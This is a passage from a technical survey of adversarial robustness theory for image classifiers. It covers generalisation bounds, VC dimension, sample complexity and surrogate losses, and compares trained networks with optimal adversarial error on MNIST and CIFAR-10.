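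(1/n) sup over w of [ Σ σ_i y_i wᵀx_i − εS‖w‖₁ ].

Maximising the two parts separately can only raise the result. The first part gives the ordinary complexity. The second is positive only when S is negative, and it is then at most ε|S| times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class. That norm is W d^(1/q), where d is the number of coordinates and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since |S| is at most √n on average, the attack adds at most

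εW d^(1/q)/√n.

Yin and colleagues also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary complexity, and at least a constant multiple of this extra term. Both facts follow from symmetry. Changing the sign of w and of all the random signs together leaves the first part unchanged and changes the sign of the second, so on average the second part cannot lower the complexity. Changing the sign of w alone changes the sign of the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so the larger of the two values is at least the second part.

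For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, n = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and W = 1, the formula gives:

| Norm that limits the weights | Largest ℓ1 norm in the class | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.00014 |
| ℓ2 | 55.4 | 0.0078 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,072 | 0.43 |

The same W restricts the three classes to very different degrees, so an ℓ1 limit does not make learning 3,000 times easier. The vector whose entries all equal 1/55.4 has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 55.4. The ℓ1 class must have W = 55.4 to include this vector, and its extra term then rises to 0.0078, the same as for the ℓ2 class. An ℓ1 limit helps when a few features are enough to classify well. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the Bayes classifier has an ℓ1 norm 9.4 times its ℓ2 norm, while the optimal classifier at a budget of 0.2 uses one feature, so its two norms are equal.

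Yin and colleagues emphasise that the extra term grows with the dimension, while the ordinary complexity has no explicit dimension in it. For images, however, the ordinary complexity also grows with the dimension, because the norm of the inputs does. If colour values lie between 0 and 1 and have a root mean square of 0.5, the ordinary complexity of the ℓ2 class is of the order of 0.5√(d/n), or 0.12. The attack adds at most a sixteenth of that, which is too little to explain a gap of 49 percentage points between training and test images.

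They trained linear classifiers on only 1,000 MNIST images to make the gap easy to see. The gap grew with the input dimension, and an ℓ1 penalty on the weights could reduce it. Their bound for K classes has an extra term of 2K√K εW d^(1/q)/(γ√n), where γ is the margin that a training image must keep under attack to count as correct. For ten classes, the ℓ2 norm and γ = 1, the extra term is 0.49. They prove no matching lower bound here, so the factor K√K may come from the proof.

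### Why networks are harder

A formula gives the best attack on a linear classifier, but the most damaging change to a network's input depends on all the weights at once. Ordinary proofs work through a network layer by layer and treat the earlier layers' outputs on the training images as fixed. Those outputs are not fixed under attack, because changing a weight in the last layer can change which altered image does the most damage, and therefore the inputs to every layer.

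Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the complexity of networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector) is at most r. It is a constant times

r(‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n)),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the sample. For images like those above, the first term is again sixteen times the second.

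To get an upper bound, they replaced the worst-case loss with a surrogate loss that is never smaller and is easier to compute. They derived it from a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, and it covers networks with one hidden layer. Khim and Loh, who independently introduced adversarial Rademacher complexity in 2018, used a different surrogate called the tree transform.

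Xiao and colleagues object that results of this kind cannot bound the gap between sample and population adversarial risk, because they measure the complexity of the surrogate loss rather than the adversarial loss. They are right, but a surrogate that always lies above the true loss still gives a valid upper limit on population adversarial error. This limit is the surrogate's average on the sample plus the complexity term, and it may be much too high if the surrogate is loose. A surrogate that lies below the true loss gives no such limit. For example, Gao and Wang (2021) used the loss under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, so their bound limits the error under that attack only.

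Xiao and colleagues say that they were the first to bound the true loss for networks with more than two layers, and that Awasthi and colleagues (2020) were the first to do so for two-layer networks.

| Result | Classifiers | Loss in the bound | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues; Khim and Loh | Linear | True adversarial loss | The gap |
| Yin and colleagues, semidefinite program | One hidden layer | Surrogate from above | Adversarial error |
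| Khim and Loh, tree transform | Deeper networks | Surrogate from above | Adversarial error |
| Gao and Wang | Deeper networks | Loss under one attack | Error under that attack |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Two layers | True adversarial loss | The gap |
| Xiao and colleagues | Any depth | True adversarial loss | The gap |

### A bound for deep networks

The central step in the proof of Xiao and colleagues compares two networks, f and g, on the same training image. Let x_f be the altered image on which f has its largest loss and x_g the one on which g does. Suppose that f's worst-case loss is the larger of the two. The loss of g at x_f is at most its loss at x_g, so

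loss of f at x_f − loss of g at x_g ≤ loss of f at x_f − loss of g at x_f.

The right side compares both networks on the same image, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. This comparison doesn't require a formula for the best attack. If two networks have similar weights, their ordinary losses are close on every image, and so are their worst-case losses.

It is then enough to lay a grid over the possible weights, fine enough that every network lies near a grid point. The number of grid points bounds the complexity through a standard result called Dudley's integral. If the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of its sum of squared weights) is at most M_j, and the activation function has slope at most 1, the complexity under an ℓ∞ attack is at most

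(24L/√n) √d (B + ε) √(N ln(3l)) M₁M₂⋯M_l,

where B is the largest absolute input value, N the number of weights and l the number of layers. The headline version of the bound omits √d because it is for ℓp attacks with p ≤ 2.

Suppose the loss falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ. For a CIFAR-10 network with 100 hidden units and one output, N is 307,300 and the bound is about 4,550 M₁M₂/γ. The theorem is informative only if twice the bound is below 1, which requires γ above 9,100 M₁M₂. But the network's output on an image never exceeds 55.4 M₁M₂. Even a network with the largest possible margin would need more than a billion training images to bring twice the bound below 1.

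The looseness may come from the proof. Xiao and colleagues also derive a lower bound of order (B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_l/√n from networks that compute linear functions. This bound has no factor for the number of weights, and it is an open question whether the true complexity has one.

They use the bound mainly to look for causes of the gap. Across their experiments, the product of the weight norms divided by the margin was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and weight norms rose with the gap. This correlation is better evidence of the causes than the size of the bound is. They also find that the remaining factors are larger in their bound than in an ordinary bound, but the ordinary bound comes from a different proof and has no factor for the network's width.

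### Adversarial VC dimension

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights and inputs, whereas the VC dimension depends only on the patterns of labels that the class of classifiers can produce. Its adversarial version is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the class can produce every combination of failures and successes under attack.

For thresholds on a line, the ordinary VC dimension is 1. If an attacker can move each example by up to ε, an example x with label 1 is misclassified when the threshold lies above x − ε, and one with label −1 is misclassified when the threshold lies at or below x + ε. As the threshold moves along the line, each example switches between correct and misclassified only once. Two examples can therefore produce at most three of the four combinations of correct and misclassified, so the adversarial VC dimension is also 1. Yin and colleagues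 report that Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers for any number of input dimensions.

Yin and colleagues object that this result cannot explain why robust classifiers generalise badly, but it doesn't contradict their own result. Both are valid limits on how misleading the sample can be. The limit from the VC dimension applies to the error rate, while theirs applies to a loss that depends on the margin.

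For other classes the adversarial dimension can be far larger than the ordinary one. Suppose there are 3,000 possible inputs, all with label 1, whose ε-balls do not overlap. For every choice of 1,000 of these inputs, F contains one classifier that answers −1 at a single point in each chosen ball, away from the input itself, and 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers answer −1 at the same point. The VC dimension of F is therefore 1, because an answer of −1 at any point identifies the classifier and so fixes its answers everywhere else. But each classifier fails under attack on exactly the 1,000 inputs chosen for it, and F can produce every combination of failures on any 1,000 inputs.

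### Why a learner may have to leave the class

In this example, suppose the population consists of 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs, all equally likely. The classifier in F that fails only on the other 1,000 has an adversarial risk of 0. A learner draws 1,000 examples from the population and must pick a member of F. It can pick one that doesn't fail on the inputs it has seen, but that classifier must fail on 1,000 of the rest, and the learner cannot tell which of these belong to the population. If the population was chosen at random, at least half of those failures fall inside it on average, so the expected adversarial risk is at least 0.25. Every classifier in F has an ordinary risk of 0, so the learner would have no difficulty without an adversary.

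The classifier that always outputs 1 is perfectly robust here, but it is not in F. A learner that may return a classifier outside F is called improper. *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, but that some classes require an improper learner. Minimising the adversarial error over F, as adversarial training attempts to do, can fail on such a class even if the optimisation is perfect.

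The example needs balls that contain very many points. Yin and colleagues report that Attias and colleagues proved bounds for an adversary with finitely many options per input. A finite number helps because, if the adversary has k options per input, the labels at kn points determine all failures on n examples. A class of VC dimension v can label that many points in at most (ekn/v)^v ways, so the adversarial dimension is at most of order v log k. For a CIFAR-10 image with 8-bit colour and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to 17 options. The bound is then about 12,600 times v, which is finite but of little use with 50,000 images.

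### How many examples any learner needs

Lower bounds on sample complexity hold for every learning rule, proper or not. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two normal classes with means μ and −μ. Bhagoji and colleagues reformulated the problem so that they could solve it for every sample size. In this form, both classes have variance 1 in each of d coordinates. The learner does not know μ, but knows that the coordinates of μ were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m.

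After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is

μ̂ = (1/(m + n)) Σ y_i x_i,

and the next input again comes from one of two normal classes, now with known means μ̂ and −μ̂. The earlier result for normal classes therefore gives both the best classifier and its adversarial risk, Q(α*(μ̂)), where α* is the distance that remains after the strongest shift. Averaging over samples gives the lowest expected risk of any learning rule.

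Bhagoji and colleagues call this value exact, but their proof leaves out the learner's remaining uncertainty about μ. Given the sample, the next input has variance s² = 1 + 1/(m + n) in each coordinate, not 1, so the exact risk is the average of Q(α*(μ̂)/s). With one coordinate, m = n = 1 and no adversary, their formula gives 0.304, while the true value is 1/3. Their formula is always slightly too low, so it is still a valid lower bound, and the difference vanishes as m + n grows.

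Schmidt and colleagues' bound amounts to half the probability that μ̂ is so small that the adversary can merge the two estimated classes completely. It ignores errors due to ordinary noise. (A figure caption in Bhagoji and colleagues' paper confuses this bound with the risk without an adversary, but their text has it right.) The following values are for d = 10,000, m = 100 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, half the typical size of a coordinate of μ:

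| Examples | Lowest risk, no adversary | Lowest adversarial risk | Schmidt and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.497 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30 | below 0.001 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

With ten examples, an ordinary learner reaches near-perfect accuracy on unattacked inputs, but the best robust learner still fails on 30 per cent of attacked inputs. The ordinary learner can add up weak evidence from 10,000 coordinates, whereas the robust learner has to ignore every coordinate whose estimated mean is below the attack budget. With so few examples, almost all the estimated means are below it.

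In the low-noise setting, where m is proportional to √d, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed lies between constant multiples of ε²d/log d and ε²d. Here ε²d is 25, which fits the table. If the budget is a fixed fraction of a typical coordinate of μ, ε²d grows in proportion to √d. An ordinary learner needs only a constant number of examples.

A learner who knew μ would typically have an adversarial risk below one in a billion, so none of this error is unavoidable in the sense of R*_ε. The bound applies to every learning rule that uses n examples, so it belongs to the last term of the four-part identity.

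### From training loss to adversarial error

Learners usually minimise a smooth loss instead of the error rate. Let φ be a decreasing loss applied to the label times the score. Even with a good guarantee for the loss, we still need to know whether a classifier with near-minimal adversarial loss also has an adversarial error close to R*_ε.

The ramp loss is 1 for negative margins and falls to 0 at margin γ. It is never below the error, and both have the same minimum over all measurable functions, because a score that takes only the values γ and −γ has equal loss and error. The excess error is therefore at most the excess loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* proves a similar bound for every loss φ for which some score t makes the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) smaller than φ(0). The excess error is at most 2.62 times the excess loss, divided by the largest amount by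 which this average can fall below φ(0). For the ramp loss, this gives a constant of 5.24, whereas the direct argument gives 1.

No convex loss, including cross-entropy, meets that condition. In the running example, with normal classes centred at −1 and 1, suppose the budget is 1.5 and the score is x/k. As k grows, the adversarial cross-entropy approaches log 2, the lowest value possible when the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable. But the threshold stays at 0, and at this budget always predicting the same class gives a lower adversarial error. Training could therefore approach the optimal loss without reaching the optimal error.

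This cannot happen in the running example when the budget is below 1. For classes with densities, a convex loss that works without an adversary also works under attack if and only if the optimal robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect the risk. The paper's bound for this case depends on how much probability an optimal attack leaves where the two labels are almost equally likely. The bound weakens as the budget approaches the point where the classes merge, and it contains a factor of 6 that appears to be an artefact of the proof.

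If R*_ε is 0, the adversarial error is at most the adversarial loss divided by φ(0). An adversarial cross-entropy of 0.1 then guarantees an error of at most 0.144. This bound uses the population loss, so an analyst who has only the training loss must first add a bound on the gap between the two.

### Rates when the class is not fixed in advance

Nonparametric theory requires no fixed class of classifiers, only that the probability of label 1, η(x), changes smoothly with the input x. Zhang and colleagues derive the best possible rates for the excess over the Bayes risk R*_0 when the adversary has an ℓ2 budget and the inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with a density bounded above and away from zero.

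Two numbers describe the problem. The smoothness s says how fast η can vary: for s ≤ 1, a move of length h changes it by at most a multiple of h^s. The margin exponent a says how rare ambiguous inputs are: the probability that η lies within t of ½ is at most a multiple of t^a. If as < 1, the worst-case excess risk of the best learner is, up to constants,

n^(−s(1+a)/(2s+d)) + ε^(s(1+a)/(s+1)).

The first term is the classical rate for learning without an adversary, and the second does not shrink with more data. The second term is proportional to ε if as > 1, and has an additional logarithm if as = 1 and s > 1. If the smoothness differs between directions, the first term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, and the second depends only on the least smooth direction.

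The exponent of the second term comes from a tradeoff that applies to every classifier. Suppose η crosses ½ briefly, on an interval of width h. A classifier that ignores the crossing gives the less likely label there, which adds about h^(s+1) to its error. A classifier that follows the crossing creates boundaries, and the adversary can attack inputs within ε of them, which adds about ε. The two increases are equal at h = ε^(1/(s+1)). The margin condition allows about h^(as−1) such intervals, and multiplying this number by ε gives the second term.

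As the budget grows, the second term overtakes the first. For s = 1 and a = ½, the change occurs at these budgets, leaving out constants:

| Dimension | First term at n = 1,000,000 | Budget at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

Below that budget, the adversary hardly affects the worst-case rate and more data helps. Above it, the second term dominates. Zhang and colleagues show that the unavoidable increase R*_ε − R*_0 is, in the worst case, of the same order as this term. Their rate therefore bounds the excess over R*_ε from above, but at large budgets it doesn't show how quickly a learner approaches R*_ε. In 3,072 dimensions, the first term would still be about 0.99 after a million examples, so the theory offers no useful guarantee for images unless we assume further structure.

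The classifier that attains the rate divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial to the labels in each. Under attack the cells must be wider, of order ε^(1/(s+1)), so that small crossings do not affect the classifier. Since s is unknown in practice, one version of the method tries many cell sizes and keeps the one with the lowest adversarial error on held-out data. On 569 breast tumour cases with three features each, this version had an average test error of 6.4 per cent over 17 budgets, compared with 6.8 per cent for an adversarially trained network.

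Wider cells can raise ordinary error. For s = 1, a = ½, one dimension and a budget of n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8). A learner that must also keep the best ordinary rate can reach only order n^(−1/3). Both rates go to zero as n grows, and with a million examples they differ by a factor of about 1.8, ignoring constants.

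## Comparing a trained classifier with the lower bound

Complexity bounds for networks are too loose to show how far a trained network is from the best possible classifier. An analyst can instead subtract the sample optimum V_n from the network's error on the same images. The difference is meaningful only if both values are computed for the same problem and the analyst knows whether each could be too high or too low.

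### What has to match

Both numbers should come from the same images, with pixel values on the same scale. Otherwise the difference also contains sampling error.

The classifier and the bound must also cover the same classes. If classes are equally common, a constant answer has an error of 0.5 with two classes and 0.9 with ten, so the error of a ten-class network can't be compared with the bound for one pair of classes. But an analyst can sort the ten classes into five pairs and average the pairs' lower bounds to get a lower bound on the ten-class error. The average is a valid bound because a ten-class classifier does no better on the images of one pair than the best two-class classifier. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used the pairing with the highest average. The result was quick to compute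 but much lower than the bound from a truncated linear program.

If the norms or budgets differ, some comparisons are still possible, because a lower bound remains valid for a stronger adversary and a certificate remains valid for a weaker one. On CIFAR-10, for example, a lower bound for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also holds for an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, and an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.74 also covers the ℓ∞ budget. The reverse inferences are not valid. Attacks usually have to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, but this constraint does not affect the matching, because the midpoint of two valid images is also valid.

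The trained classifier and the lower bound must be evaluated with the same loss. With three or more classes, a deterministic network may be unable to reach an optimum computed for randomised classifiers.

Finally, both numbers must use the same definition of error. Many papers report an attack's success rate only among images that the network labels correctly. If a network mislabels 10 per cent of images without an attack and the attack succeeds on 30 per cent of the rest, the error under attack is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, which is the figure to compare with V_n. Dai and colleagues also warn against comparing their optimum with concentration bounds, which use a different loss and assume that the classifier makes some errors without an attack.

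### Which side each number is on

In the following table, n is the number of independent examples behind each number and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

| Number | What it bounds | Side | Correction for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sample optimum | R*_ε | Below | Subtract √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
| Optimum of a truncated program | Sample optimum, and so R*_ε | Below | Subtract √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
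| Error under attack, fresh images | R_ε(f) | Below | Subtract √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
| Certified error, fresh images | R_ε(f), and so R*_ε | Above | Add √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
| Error under attack, training images | Risk of f on those images | Below | Needs a complexity bound |
| Certified error, training images | Risk of f on those images, and so the sample optimum | Above | Needs a complexity bound |

A CLEVER score has no place in the table because it can err in either direction.

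### How much error is avoidable

A classifier's avoidable error is its adversarial risk minus the optimum. In an invented example, the exact optimum on a finite dataset is 0.05, attacks on the classifier find an error of 0.30, and its certified error is 0.45. The classifier's adversarial risk on the dataset is therefore between 0.30 and 0.45, so its avoidable error is between 0.25 and 0.40. No sampling correction is needed because all three figures are for the same images.

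If the analyst knows only that the optimum lies between 0.05 and 0.08, the range widens to 0.22–0.40. The lower end corresponds to an optimum of 0.08 and the upper end to an optimum of 0.05.

To bound the avoidable error in the population, suppose the optimum of 0.05 comes from 10,000 independent examples and the other two figures come from 10,000 fresh ones. With 97.5 per cent confidence in each bound, the correction for sampling error is 0.014, so the classifier's risk is at most 0.464 and R*_ε is at least 0.036. The avoidable error is therefore at most about 0.43. It could also be zero, because R*_ε may lie far above its lower bound, as in the earlier example with pure-noise labels.

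To prove that some of the error is avoidable, the analyst needs an upper bound on R*_ε. A second classifier with a certified error of 0.25 on the fresh images would provide one. R*_ε would then be at most 0.264 and the first classifier's risk at least 0.286, so at least 0.02 of the first classifier's error would be avoidable. If the second classifier's 0.25 were only its error under a particular attack, it would not provide an upper bound, because a stronger attack might raise it.

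The published CIFAR-10 models, with errors under attack of 53 per cent in 2019 and 34 per cent in 2021, come close to such a proof. If the attacks on the 2021 model missed nothing, and both figures come from the full set of 10,000 test images, at least 16 percentage points of the 2019 model's error were avoidable. But the attacks may have missed some errors, and researchers have used these test images for years to choose between models, so the images are not entirely fresh.

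### Two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues made the first comparison in 2019, on the same training images of classes 3 and 7 for which they had computed the optimum. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18, a deeper standard network, on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training, which attacks each training image and fits the network to the altered image. The attack was projected gradient descent, a standard method. Without an attack, the networks' accuracies were 99.9 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97 per cent on CIFAR-10.

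Under the ℓ2 norm, the networks' error on attacked images exceeded the optimum, and the gap grew with the budget. The gap was especially large on CIFAR-10. Since the attack may have missed some errors, the true gaps on these images are at least as large as reported.

Training did not converge at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that at these budgets, much of the attacked data lies close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, this can only mean the boundary that the network learned. Dai and colleagues later found that the lowest possible error on the training images of all ten classes is 0 at a budget of 2.0, so at 1.5 some classifier labels every training image correctly under attack.

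The ℓ∞ results also show that training can fail at a budget where the optimum is 0. For CIFAR-10, the optimum stayed at 0 up to a budget of about 0.2, but existing defences had worked only up to 0.1. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the optimum was almost always 0 below a budget of 0.5, at which the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Adversarial training worked only up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues propose using the bound to decide whether a budget is large or small, but although a high optimum shows that a budget is too large, training may still fail when the optimum is low.

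Part of the gap in error rates might arise because networks are trained to minimise cross-entropy rather than error. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, tested this by computing the optimal cross-entropy for the same pairs of classes, with 5,000 training images per class. They trained ResNet-18 and measured its loss under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training came close to the optimum. TRADES, an alternative method that also penalises changes in the network's predictions, did worse. On CIFAR-10, the gap from the optimum was far larger, even at moderate budgets.

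They also tried replacing the ordinary training labels with soft labels, which are the probabilities that the optimal classifier gives to each class. At large budgets, the optimal classifier may favour the wrong class for some images, so they set a minimum for the probability of the correct one. The table shows the adversarial cross-entropy on Fashion-MNIST, with the training loss followed by the test loss:

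| ℓ2 budget | Optimum on training images | Ordinary labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 / 0.348 | 0.326 / 0.331 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 / 0.451 | 0.419 / 0.420 |

The paper's caption labels these figures as accuracies, but the text uses them as losses. A network that always gives both classes a probability of ½ has a loss of 0.693, so ResNet-18 still learned something useful at a budget of 5.0. The smaller network had stopped converging at a lower budget two years earlier.

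The gap was much larger for the error rate than for cross-entropy. The two gaps have different units, and a small gap in cross-entropy can accompany a large gap in error rate. Suppose two images of different classes conflict. The lowest achievable cross-entropy is 0.693, which comes from giving each correct label a probability of ½. If the attack can push both probabilities down to 0.49, the loss is 0.713, only 0.02 above the optimum. But a network that outputs its more probable label then fails on both images, for an error rate of 1, while the best classifier fails on only one, for an error rate of ½.

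Optimising cross-entropy can therefore explain only part of the gap in error rates because, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, the networks also fail to reach the optimal cross-entropy loss.

### Three and ten classes

Dai and colleagues compared trained networks with the exact optimum on three-class problems, using 1,000 images each of the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST and of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. They trained with TRADES because ordinary adversarial training did worse. On CIFAR-10, a large network's error did not fall much below 0.6 at an ℓ2 budget for which the optimum was close to 0. This is barely better than always predicting the same class, which gives an error of 0.667 on three equal classes.

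The gap is much larger than in the two-class studies, so they conclude that robust training has more trouble fitting the training data when there are more classes. But some of the increase comes from the number of classes itself. Unless a network does worse than always predicting the same class, its gap can be at most 0.5 with two equal classes and 0.667 with three. A network whose training has failed completely will therefore have a larger gap on three classes than on two.

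Finding the exact optimum for all ten classes and the full training sets required too much computation, so Dai and colleagues bounded it from both sides. The lower bound came from truncated programs. The upper bound generalises a result about graphs by Caro and Wei. If we put the data points in a random order and keep only those that come before all their neighbours in the conflict graph, no two kept points conflict, so some deterministic classifier is right on all of them under attack. A point with d neighbours is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), and some order keeps at least as many points as the sum of these probabilities.

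In the earlier example with eight points and ε = 0.5, the sum is 4.67, so some classifier must be right on at least five points. Its error is at most 0.375, which equals the lower bound from matching. Dai and colleagues improved the method by making points with a high value in the truncated program more likely to come early.

At small budgets, the lower and upper bounds on the optimal error nearly coincided, and the trained networks' errors were well above both. The upper bound began to rise sharply at a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. The gap at small budgets is strong evidence of avoidable error on the training images, because a lower bound on the networks' error exceeded an upper bound on the optimum.

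Dai and colleagues also list the best certified models from a public leaderboard:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Lowest certified error | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

These differences are weaker evidence because some of the 0.6 may come from images that are safe but have no certificate. Leaderboards also normally score models on test images, while the optimum is for training images. The table therefore gives an upper limit on each model's avoidable error, but doesn't prove that any of the error is avoidable.

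### Why other studies find limits on CIFAR-10

At the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the sample optimum for cats and dogs is 0. The ℓ2 result of Dai and colleagues implies that it is also 0 for all ten classes. An optimum of 0 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 means that any two training images of different classes are more than 4 apart in ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ adversary can move each image by at most 1.74 in that distance, so it cannot make two such images coincide.

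Two studies from 2024 nevertheless suggest substantial limits on robustness. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun) derives a limit on certified accuracy from the Bayes error. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues) examines how robustness grows with scale and how well people recognise attacked images. Neither result contradicts the lower bound of zero from matching, because each depends on a different assumption.

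A lower bound based on the Bayes error needs an estimate of the population distribution. The adversary can add random noise within the budget, so the Bayes risk of the noised population is a valid lower bound on R*_ε. In the running example, uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a bound of 0.168, well below the R*_ε of 0.309. But if an analyst adds noise within the budget only to the CIFAR-10 training images, the classes still don't overlap and the Bayes risk stays at 0. A positive bound must therefore come from assumptions about images outside the dataset or about uncertainty in the labels.

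Such an assumption can easily make the limit too high. A common way to estimate a density is to center a narrow normal distribution on every data point. If these distributions have a standard deviation of 1 in the running example, the estimated Bayes risk is 0.240 even with unlimited data and no adversary, while the true value is 0.159. Such an estimate is a lower bound on R*_ε only if the density model does not create overlap between the classes that the population lacks.

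The matching calculation leaves out label uncertainty because it treats every official label as certain. If annotators disagree about an image, its label could have been different, and the population has a positive Bayes risk that doesn't show up in a dataset with one label per image.

Extrapolating from larger models and datasets estimates the lowest adversarial error that people are likely to achieve with a particular family of training methods, not the population's R*_ε. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, and a different method may follow another trend.

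Human errors depend on what counts as the correct label. Suppose an attack makes a cat look like a dog to everyone. Under adversarial risk the correct answer is still "cat", so people get this image wrong. A classifier that has memorised the training set can still get it right, because the altered image is within the attack budget of a training image of a cat and not of any training image of a dog. Human error is therefore not a lower bound for every classifier, but it is a reason to doubt that the budget preserves the meaning of every image, and so to doubt that an error of 0 is a sensible goal.

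### Explaining the gap

The comparisons by Bhagoji, Dai and their colleagues use the training images, and a shortage of examples can't explain errors on those images. On Fashion-MNIST, the training and test losses were almost equal, so more data would probably have changed little. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues cite made nearly all its errors on new images.

A shortage of examples could produce this pattern, but so could a high R*_ε, as when the labels are pure noise. We can distinguish the two explanations only by finding a better classifier, and the progress of published models suggests that much of the earlier error was avoidable.

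Another possibility is that the network can't represent a sufficiently robust classifier, although for a dataset without conflicts, a wide enough network can. An image's distance to the nearest training dog minus its distance to the nearest training cat is a continuous function that is positive throughout the ε-balls around the cats and negative throughout those around the dogs. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network can approximate this function closely enough to get every sign right in those balls. García Trillos and colleagues similarly suggest that allowing all measurable classifiers may lower the optimum only slightly when networks have billions of parameters.

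The networks in these experiments were much smaller, so their architecture may still have mattered. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, the larger ResNet-101 reduced the cross-entropy from 0.45 to 0.42, compared with an optimum of 0.401. More than 15 alternative activation functions made no significant difference. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, larger networks helped only slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones. Where a larger network does help, it may be because it is easier to train.

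The soft-label experiment separates the effects of training and architecture more clearly. At a budget of 5.0, soft labels reduced the network's training loss from 0.451 to 0.419. The lowest loss that the architecture allows is therefore at most 0.419, so at least 0.032 of the original gap of 0.050 came from training. At a budget of 4.6, by the same reasoning, at least 0.023 of the gap of 0.044 came from training. These figures assume that AutoAttack measured both losses accurately. The experiment is the best evidence here that optimisation contributes to the gap, but it covers only one pair of clothing classes and one loss.

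Robust learning may also be computationally hard. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that, for some tasks, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier in the statistical query model, where the learner sees estimated population averages instead of individual examples. The proof concerns specially constructed tasks, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is one of them. For two classes, hardness can't explain a failure to find a robust classifier for the training images, because matching constructs an optimal one efficiently. The algorithm from 2021 finds the best cross-entropy for 10,000 images in tens of seconds. But its classifier is defined by the training images, and its optimality doesn't extend to new ones. Learning a robust classifier for the population, or finding the best weights for a given network, could still be computationally hard.
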